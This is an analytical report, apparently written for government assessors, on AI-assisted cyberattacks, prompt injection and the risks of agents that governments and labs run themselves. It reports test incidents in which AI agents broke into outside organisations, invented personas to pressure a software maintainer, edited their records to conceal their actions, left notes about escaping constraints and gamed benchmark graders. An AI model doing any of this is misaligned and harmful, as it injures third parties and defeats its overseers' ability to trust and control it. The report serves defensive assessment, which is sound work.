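Real attacks include what cyber ranges leave out, such as alert security teams and people who decide whom to attack. But they aren't controlled experiments. Victims often keep quiet, attackers don't explain their methods, and no comparison group attacks the same targets without an agent.

An assessor reading an incident report should first check who observed the attack. An AI company can see the instructions its model received, but not most of what happened inside the victim's network. The victim can see the intrusion, but may have to guess whether an agent or an ordinary script caused it. A government agency may hear both accounts but publish only a summary.

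The assessor then needs to separate the agent's work from people's work and find out which successes someone has verified. The hardest part is judging whether the attack would have happened anyway. If a gang would have robbed the same firm without an agent, the robbery is not evidence of uplift, though the agent may have made it cheaper.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, which used its coding agent, Claude Code, in mid-September 2025, two months before disclosing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had built a framework that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They pretended to work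 for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the affected organisations.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed its findings and decided whether to go ahead. After a break-in, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision about which data to take.

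Anthropic says Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and its examples suggest that Claude's share of the time was even larger. Finding and exploiting one weakness took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to 20 minutes of a person's. If the shorter times are paired with each other, and the longer times likewise, people account for only 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. The examples leave out choosing targets and building the framework, which may explain the difference.

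The time people spent on the campaign is a poor measure of how much they contributed. Someone who took ten minutes to reject a reckless step could have saved the whole campaign from exposure. The group's framework, which was ordinary software, also did some of the work by tracking each attack and moving it from one phase to the next. The pace reached several operations per second, which rules out a person typing every instruction. Anthropic treats that pace as proof that the AI was working autonomously, but a script can work just as fast, so speed alone doesn't show how many decisions the model made.

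Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six of the 30 targets, the campaign's success rate was 10% to 20%. The true number could be higher, since Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. Even access to three valuable networks might be a very good result for an intelligence service.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, much as users of research agents have to check for false matches. A bad credential can waste a spy's time, and the failed login may also trigger an alarm. These errors also make the agent's own records weak evidence of success. Anthropic says it validated the intrusions, but its report doesn't explain how.

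Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It has "high confidence" in this, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but the report doesn't present the evidence. Anthropic may have relied on account details, working hours and the list of targets. Since outsiders can't weigh the evidence, an assessor should report the attribution as Anthropic's judgement and avoid basing further conclusions on it.

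Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check their own networks. Without them, outsiders can't test Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, another researcher, doubted that attackers could get much better work out of the model than ordinary users do. His objection is weaker, because Anthropic itself describes unreliable work and few successes, and agents have since completed long attacks on cyber ranges.

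Some of these attacks would probably have happened without Claude. The group was well resourced, and it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that any competent hacker could use. But without the agent, it would have struggled to run so many operations at once with so little human effort. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so it had people ready to use what the agent obtained. The case is good evidence that agents increase the output of a capable organisation, but much weaker evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns, because no such group took part.

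### Stolen passwords and a malware laboratory

GAO's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity summarises a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attack reportedly compromised several devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

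AI may have helped the attacker try more devices, but the attacker got in using stolen passwords. Someone with the same passwords and a simple script could probably have entered some of the same devices. The case therefore supports the claim that AI can help a novice attack more targets, but not that it lets a novice do what only experts could do before.

In the other case, from June 2026, attackers used several agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents found new techniques in published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. GAO doesn't describe a victim, so an assessor should count this as preparation for an attack, not as a successful attack.

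The preparation still matters because agents have improved least at evasion in recent tests. An attacker can fail many times in a private laboratory without alerting anyone, but the real target may have defences that the laboratory didn't include.

GAO drew both cases from industry reporting. An assessor who has read a company's original account should not count GAO's summary as independent confirmation.

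### Did attacks surge in late 2026?

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC blames "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect AI models to hacking tools. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. The best known is ARTEX, which a developer released publicly in July 2026. It has no built-in model, so users choose one.

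The NCSC's account doesn't include the number of attacks. Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements could be true, because victims may take weeks to notice an attack and an annual review takes time to write. Also, if existing attackers switch to agents, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total stays the same.

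Better detection could produce a similar effect. The NCSC finds that attacks using these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Suppose defenders notice 40% of ordinary attacks and 80% of those that use agents. If every attacker switched to an agent, the number of detected attacks would double even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex", which makes it much easier to identify than a careful group's private tool. Quieter agents could have the opposite effect and make official counts too low.

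Japan has actual counts of data breaches because companies there must report breaches of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The figures below come from *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and the daily rates are calculated from those figures.

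| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Japan received about five times as many reports per day in October as in September, but the number of attacks may have risen by less, because one attack on a supplier can lead many companies to file reports. On 13 November, for example, an attack on a service run by the company Plaid led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If 30% of those companies each filed a report, that one attack would produce as many reports as Japan received in early October beyond what it would have received at September's rate.

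The same article describes a private survey that counts breaches at suppliers of business cloud services. These numbered fewer than ten a month until the summer but reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. This is better evidence of a real rise, because it counts the suppliers and not all their customers. Large leaks also became more frequent. Four of the six incidents since April that each exposed more than ten million people's data came in the first 16 days of October, which more diligent reporting of small breaches can't easily explain.

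None of these figures measures AI's contribution. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. The often-repeated total of 260 million people affected is also misleading because it counts some people several times, though it excludes financial and telecommunications firms.

The American evidence has more technical detail but gives no total. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as an executive order requires. It lists traces that network defenders can look for, which Anthropic's 2025 report did not, but it doesn't name victims or estimate how many attacks succeeded. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks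 targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cyber agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. "Targeting" an organisation in a critical sector can mean probing its website, which is much less serious than shutting down a power station.

Even a specific claim that an attack succeeded can change between versions of the same alert. An earlier alert, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), reported a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, whose backup service many firms use. One version says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the alert's date, reproduces a version that refers only to "attempted sign-ins". The second wording may be a correction. It describes 2,250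 attempts, and far fewer may have succeeded.

The attack on the European Commission also needs careful interpretation. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and later called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). POLITICO named the tool as ARTEX, but the Commission did not. Payroll, leave requests and other staff services were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days, but the Commission had taken several services offline to protect them, so its own response may have caused part of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. It had also disclosed two other incidents in 2026, both before ARTEX appeared, so attackers did not need this tool to get in.

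Timing can also mislead. The FBI published its November alert during a series of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged linking them to ARTEX and that several had technical causes.

AI-assisted attacks probably did become more common from about September. Agencies in two countries investigated incidents and recognised the tools, and the Japanese supplier figures rose at about the same time. The size of the rise is unknown, so a government should not treat Japan's fivefold increase in reports as a fivefold increase in the threat.

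### Cheap models and resold access

Much of the spread depends on models that no provider can switch off. The FBI reports that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially the low-cost DeepSeek Flash family. These models are capable enough and show no obvious safeguards when a user describes an attack as security testing. Anyone can use them, so their origin is weak evidence of who is attacking. ARTEX can also use American models such as Claude and GPT.

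Removing the ARTEX framework didn't stop its spread. Its developer, who denies responsibility for crimes committed with it, took down the original copy on 8 October, but other people had already copied and modified it, and a commercial version was available. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, so the figure measures adoption of the tool rather than the number of attacks.

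Attackers can also buy access to a commercial model from an illegal reseller. The NCSC says attacks are getting cheaper partly because of these resellers and cheap open models. Resale hides the real customer from the developer, and a customer whose account is banned may just switch to another. But the model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests and study suspicious activity, which it can't do with an open-weight model. A spy might therefore accept a weaker open model to avoid leaving records with a foreign company or a criminal reseller.

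The cost of an attempt affects which attacks are worth trying. In AISI's range tests, a full attempt cost about $85 with a leading model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a successful attack earns a criminal $10,000 and the model is the only expense, the criminal breaks even when one attempt in 118 succeeds with the leading model, or one in about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model can therefore fail far more often and still be profitable. Criminals also have other costs, such as handling stolen data and moving money, so the real gap between the break-even rates is narrower.

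### What states gain

Intelligence services already have much of what an agent lacks. They know which secrets they want, employ analysts who can use stolen material, and can protect their hackers from arrest at home. An agent mainly lets each person run more operations. In Anthropic's database example, a person spent at most 20 minutes on a job that took Claude up to six hours. At that rate, one operator could approve 24 such jobs in an eight-hour day. The real number would be lower because someone also has to check the agent's work for false claims.

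The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency's chief executive has also warned that states including China and Russia increasingly use AI in their cyber activity, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Early detection is a bigger problem for spies than for thieves. An intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's email for three years can't have an agent setting off alarms on the first night. It could use agents for the early search and leave the work that must go undetected to people, which is roughly what GTG-1002 appears to have done. Public tools may help a state hide in another way, because a state that uses ARTEX looks like thousands of other users. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says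 Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both states and criminals use it. The FBI's own summary refers more vaguely to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", so the public evidence for state use is limited.

Smaller states may gain more in relative terms than the leading cyber powers. A country with ten good hackers could use agents to do work that used to take a hundred people, if the ten can supervise them. Little public evidence is available to test this. The best-documented case involves a well-resourced group, and successful secret operations rarely become public.

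Governments are also openly planning to use agents. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 calls for rapid adoption of agentic AI to defend networks and disrupt adversaries. The strategy is evidence of intent, but it does not show that the agents work or that agencies have deployed them widely. Given that intent, assessors should expect rival states to build similar systems and should not treat state use of agents as peculiar to China or Russia.

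### What criminal groups gain

The 2026 evidence shows the clearest gains for criminal groups that already know how to make money from an intrusion. The FBI links ARTEX to financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. It also reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

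A gang with many possible victims can tolerate failed attempts, and may not mind if a victim discovers the theft the next day. ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old applications. In the earlier ports example, a forgotten page for haulage contractors could be a bigger weakness than the booking system.

Official accounts differ on whether this amounts to new ability. The NCSC says the tools in these frameworks provide "no new capability", but also credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the individual techniques are old but the agent applies them faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost, which Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift.

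Criminals who use agents still need people to decide which stolen files are worth money, negotiate with victims, launder the payment and keep partners from cheating or talking to the police. A gang that can already do these things can earn more from extra intrusions. But if its negotiators can handle only five victims a week, access to fifty more networks will not increase its income tenfold. It could sell the surplus access to other criminals, who would then also benefit from the agent.

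### What lone individuals gain

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. A senior NCSC official instead tied the risk of widespread exploitation to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The two are probably describing different tasks. Expertise still helps in finding new flaws in well-tested software, while a packaged framework can search for weak passwords and known mistakes with little help.

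An individual can therefore do more damage than before to badly protected targets. The February 2026 case supports this, although the attacker reportedly compromised only a few devices. There is no public case of a novice using an agent to take over a well-defended government network.

Staying hidden is particularly hard for people working alone. A novice may not recognise which actions leave evidence, has no colleague to check the agent's claims, and may not know how to sell a stolen database safely. These problems will not stop someone who only wants attention or revenge, since they may not need payment or long-term access to the network. A lone attacker with a grudge may therefore be a more realistic concern than one who becomes a professional criminal.

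Known cases may misrepresent who benefits. Careless novices are easier to catch, and their use of AI is easier to document, while skilled groups can hide both the attack and the tools. Public incident reports therefore probably overrepresent individuals and underrepresent intelligence services.

### How much ordinary security still prevents

The NCSC believes established good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The technical evidence supports this. Many of the weaknesses in the FBI's ARTEX alert are familiar ones, such as weak administrator passwords and services that don't require a login. In some cases, security software on individual machines blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network.

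But organisations have known about these weaknesses for years without fixing them all, and agents make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose a ministry has 200 systems connected to the internet and properly secures 98% of them, leaving four weak. A human attacker with time to examine 20 at random has a 35% chance of finding at least one weak system. An agent that examines all 200 will reach all four. A break-in becomes much more likely, even though the ministry's security hasn't changed and the agent hasn't used a new technique.

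If an intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, an alert that nobody reads until morning is of little use. The FBI therefore advises organisations to automate basic responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards. However, a false alarm could then cut off a service that people need. David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that more ambitious defences run by autonomous AI are not yet mature enough to rely on, and he expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

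The NCSC also assessed only the attacks it has seen, and it warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect. Good practice would still close many of the routes they use to get in, but defenders would have fewer chances to notice the attacks that got through.

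## Assess the agents that governments and laboratories run themselves

An agent that a ministry runs is already inside the ministry's network, whereas an outside attacker has to find a way in. The US Department of Energy plans to use agents to automate scientific research, and the America First Policy Institute expects the armed forces to use them for reconnaissance and logistics. The institute also reports that many agencies are delaying adoption because the independence and tools that make agents useful also make them hard to control.

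Assessors can start by treating an agent as an insider, like a contractor with a login. Security teams already know how to limit which files a contractor can open, record what the contractor does and cancel the login when the job ends. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly describes access control, monitoring and secure inputs as long-standing software problems, and trust as the core difficulty with agents.

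The comparison with contractors is limited because a model has no history of debts, grievances or foreign contacts for vetting officers to check. An agent might also obey a note in a file that reads "email the payroll database to this address", which a contractor would probably report.

### When an outsider hijacks the agent

Suppose the official at the transport ministry now has a browsing agent that can also read the ministry's email. The agent visits a port's website, where someone has hidden an instruction to forward recent messages. The model receives both the official's request and the web page as text, and has to work out which instructions to follow. If it follows the hidden instruction, the attack, known as prompt injection, has succeeded.

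OpenAI published figures on this when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. They compare how often the model resisted with how often an o3-based version of Operator, the company's earlier browsing agent, did.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions or attempted data theft in a text browser (artificial examples) | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in a visual browser | 95% | 89% |
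| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

The newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse at protecting data, so calling it "more resistant to prompt injection" would have been misleading. The results also depended heavily on the test, and an agency that saw only the 99.5% figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

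These figures are out of date because OpenAI has replaced the underlying models several times. An agency should ask for the same measurements on the exact version it plans to use, and for the number of test cases behind each percentage.

Even an agent that resists each hostile page with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, has about a 40% chance of failing at least once across ten pages (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At 67% resistance that chance is 98%, and at 99.5% it is 5%.

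Most pages are harmless, so an assessor also needs to estimate how many hostile ones the agents will read. If one page in a thousand is hostile, an agent that reads 200 pages a day will read a hostile one about every five days, and a department with 50 such agents will read ten a day. The 40% is then the department's daily chance of at least one failure, even though no single agent seems to be doing anything risky.

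Attackers can make the true chance of a successful attack higher or lower. Someone who copies the same failed text onto ten pages may gain nothing from the last nine. But a foreign intelligence service could buy the same product, test attack text on it in private and publish only what works. The average resistance in a developer's tests does little to predict whether an attack already tested on the same agent will succeed.

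OpenAI's percentages also leave out the defences around the model. At launch, the company added automated filters, restricted the agent's network access and switched off its memory. The agent had to ask the user before taking certain actions and paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. If a filter caught 90% of the instructions that got past the model, a 5% failure rate per page would fall to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one failure over ten pages would fall from 40% to 5%. The gain would be smaller if the filter tended to miss the same instructions as the model.

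Confirmation requests are another useful layer. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before at least 99.9% of the most critical ones, such as payments. However, OpenAI measured this as protection against the agent's own mistakes. A hijacked agent might ask less often or describe the action as routine.

### Permissions determine how much damage is possible

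An attacker can use a hidden instruction to steal data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to something worth stealing and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The ministry could use one agent with no access to internal files to read port websites, and another with no internet connection to work on those files. A person would then move the few figures needed from one to the other. This is slower, but an attacker who took complete control of the first agent would get nothing secret.

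Agencies often have a reason to do the opposite, since the quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use an official's login. That login may give the agent access to 40,000 documents when it needs only a dozen for the report on container traffic.

Excess permissions also make mistakes worse when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, cites a case that ABC News reported in August as an example of an agent meeting its goal in an unintended way. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The consequences were trivial, but an agent with similar access to a hospital's waiting list could do real harm while trying to help one patient.

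### Unsanctioned action during tests

The gym assistant took an unsanctioned action, which is the second way an agency's own agent can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* is the most detailed public account of much more serious behaviour. In July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

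In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

One agent took most of the actions in a long effort to finish its task. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances.

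AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. The agents had open internet access, which they needed to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody can buy the models in that configuration. The agents did not break out of the test environment. No one had told them to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary.

Some task prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This probably encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the main agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. It also can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so 10 in 122 isn't a sound forecast for an office agent.

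Two developers reported similar events that month. In the OpenAI incident, models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cyber test and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

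In another test, in June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The case resembles the failed attempt on the US Department of Education's site, except that this agent gained access.

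The organisations involved were often slow to notice. OpenAI apparently learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week late, when Hugging Face described it publicly. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had not detected anything. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, two months after it happened, and reported it on 10 September by writing to a government agency's general inbox, according to *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026).

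A government assessing an AI laboratory therefore has to look at the agents the laboratory runs internally as well as the products it sells. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of public ones. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. Outsiders may also hear little about what internal models do. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, who says companies face stronger pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, while incidents contained within a laboratory's own systems can stay hidden.

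### When agents influence one another

In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the ten affected runs were not independent. CNAS also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping internal constraints.

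Ordinary office agents can affect each other without any such intent. For example, one agent might read tender documents and write summaries that another uses to prepare payments. A hidden instruction in a tender could pass into the summary, and the payment agent would then receive the attacker's text from a trusted source. Its owners may think it is safe because it never reads anything directly from outside.

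Shared memory can spread a harmful instruction from one agent to others. Suppose ten agents each have a 2% chance per week of saving such an instruction. If each uses only its own notes, its chance of being affected stays at 2%. If all ten read and follow the same notes, each agent's chance rises to about 18%, because an instruction saved by any of them affects them all.

Using a second agent to check the first can help, but if both run on the same model, text that misleads the first may also mislead the second. An assessor should test all the agents together, and should plant a harmful instruction in one agent's input to see how far it spreads.

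### A threat with no hostile actor

Nobody at AISI, OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to attack anyone. AISI concludes that its agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and that deception emerged as a by-product.

This changes what the size of the threat depends on. The number of hostile groups no longer matters, but the amount of work an organisation gives its agents does. A rough estimate is

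incidents per month = tasks per month × chance of an unsanctioned action per task × share that controls fail to stop.

If an agency's agents run 50,000 tasks a month, one task in 10,000 leads to a harmful unsanctioned action, and controls stop 90% of those actions, the agency should expect one incident every two months. Doubling its use of agents would raise that to one a month, even if the model and the controls were as good as before. The chance that a task leads to a harmful action is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it probably varies widely between tasks.

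Some familiar defences also fail against agents. A government can't deter an agent by threatening sanctions, or learn its plans by intercepting messages between conspirators. The victims are hard to predict too, because an agent may act against whatever obstructs its goal. A health statistics website and a volunteer who maintains free software would both have ranked low on a list of likely targets.

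The victim may also blame the wrong party. If a defence ministry's research agent broke into a rival government's server while looking for a public document, the rival would see an intrusion from a military network and have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it. A ministry needs records good enough to establish what happened, and someone who can quickly explain it to the other government.

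### Sovereign agents or badly designed tests?

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, goes much further. It distinguishes two kinds of agent that operate outside human control. A persistent agent still pursues a fixed goal, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) sums up the worry as agents that never stop. The CNAS report lists seven capabilities, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent. The first two in the table below amount to "minimal sovereignty". The second column compares the list with the test incidents of 2026.

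| Capability | Evidence from the 2026 test incidents |
|---|---|
| Keep its own model and computers running | None reported |
| Change its own goals | None reported; the agents were working on assigned tasks |
| Acquire resources | Limited: stolen credentials and newly created accounts |
| Grow a population of copies | None reported |
| Coordinate with other agents | Limited: public messages and reused accounts |
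| Resist shutdown | No clear case, apart from the notes in OpenAI's systems |
| Improve itself | None reported |

So the incidents provide some evidence for the later capabilities but none for the two that define a sovereign agent. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* reaches the same conclusion about the Hugging Face case. The models were still on OpenAI's computers, did not copy themselves and did not try to obtain new machines, so somebody could have switched them off. On the 0-to-5 scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the incidents also fall far short of level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and large-scale harm occurs.

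Many security specialists think the incidents reflect poor security practices more than dangerous AI. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, did not blame malice in the AI and called for tighter isolation, close supervision and a way to stop agents immediately. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber agency CISA, told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, blames the laboratories' security practices and the regulations that govern them.

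Other critics doubt that an agent could survive on its own. Johnson quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need specialised machines found almost only in data centres. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead the NCSC, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, objecting that the warning did not explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

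Tait's argument is convincing for the largest closed models but weaker for open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agent built on one doesn't need to steal anything, and a person could deliberately start it on rented computers. If those computers cost $20 an hour, the agent would need about $175,000 a year, and the hosting company, a bank or the police could each cut it off. These constraints make a large, growing population of such agents hard to sustain. They offer weaker protection against one agent with a patient sponsor, although an agent that depends on a sponsor is not fully sovereign.

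The critics have the better explanation of what happened in July. Open internet access, missing filters and faulty prompts account for much of AISI's incident, and ordinary monitoring ended it. This should not reassure an agency much, because it can set up its own agents just as carelessly as a laboratory can set up a test. The gym assistant took an unsanctioned action in ordinary use, when it was not in a cyber test and no one had switched off its filters. CNAS's scenario remains a forecast, which an assessor can track by watching for the first agent that pays for its own computers or keeps working after its task has ended.

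### A checklist for an agency

Governments have begun to write guidance on these risks. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns about agents that find shortcuts to a goal. In the United States, CAISI asked outside experts for information on agent security, and CNAS's March paper was a reply. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles, which start with design, move on to testing and end with operation. An agency could follow the same order and add the lessons from AISI's incident:

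1. Define the job. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* warns that suppliers can meet a vague request for "agentic capabilities" with very different systems. The agency should specify which tools the agent will use, how long it may run and what it must never do. If a fixed script can do the job, the agency doesn't need an agent.

2. Fix ordinary weaknesses in the network. An agent looking for a shortcut can use a weak password as easily as a criminal can. AISI recommends the NCSC's free Early Warning service and its Cyber Essentials standard, including for suppliers.

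3. Give the agent its own identity and the fewest permissions that will do. Its login should expire when the task ends, and the records should show which official started it. Agents that read outside material should not also hold secrets.

4. Block internet access unless someone can justify it. AISI now plans to do this for its cyber ranges. A list of approved sites would have been enough for the report on container traffic.

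5. Store records where the agent can't change them. The agent in AISI's tests edited its public activity after someone challenged it, so an agency can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

6. Test the complete system before using it. Testers should include hostile pages, a group of agents working together and a task that is impossible within the rules. In the last case, the agent should stop and report the problem.

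7. Watch the agent while it works. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July activity only after it had happened. Monitoring built for the agent could block an action that falls outside its task.

8. Practise stopping it. Closing the program may leave behind accounts, messages or scheduled jobs that another agent could use. Staff should know how to cancel every login and find what the agent created.

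9. Reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. An official who spends one minute on each of 300 requests a day loses five hours and will soon stop reading them. Twelve important requests take 12 minutes.

10. Prepare to hear from a victim, or to become one. The agency needs a monitored address for reports about agents, and a named person who can act on them. After the Medicare incident, Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government entities, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

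The agency should go through the list again whenever it changes the model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

Hartman acknowledges that controls somewhat reduce an agent's capability and speed. A day's delay hardly matters for a report on container traffic, so the ministry can use all of them. Delay matters more when an agent defends a network, because some intruders gain privileged access in under three hours. The agency could approve a few reversible actions in advance, such as isolating a laptop, and still require a person's decision before the agent shuts down a service or acts on anything outside the agency's own network.

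## Find where security assessments fall short and correct them

An assessment can go out of date, as AISI's judgement on internet access did. It can also have faults from the first day of testing. Some of these faults overstate an agent's capability and others understate it, so an assessor can't correct them by adding the same safety margin to every score.

### When an agent looks up the answers

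Contamination inflates a model's test score when the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. Developers can keep test questions out of a model's training data, but a research agent can still find the answers online. OpenAI faced this problem when it tested deep research on hacking puzzles. An agent may find a published solution and copy the hidden text that it should have obtained by breaking into a system, or it may come across part of a solution without looking for one. OpenAI doesn't count reading solutions to different puzzles as contamination.

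Agents can look up the answers to a test or exploit the way it is scored. Hamin and Edelman call the first problem "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming". They searched CAISI's past test records for both in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

| Test | What agents did | Records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched for the hidden text or a walkthrough | At least 0.3% |
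| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Switched off the checks on their work | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

Even shares this small can badly distort a low score. If a model appeared to succeed in 10% of attempts on the last test, and 4.8 of those percentage points came from crashing servers, almost half of its apparent successes would be false.

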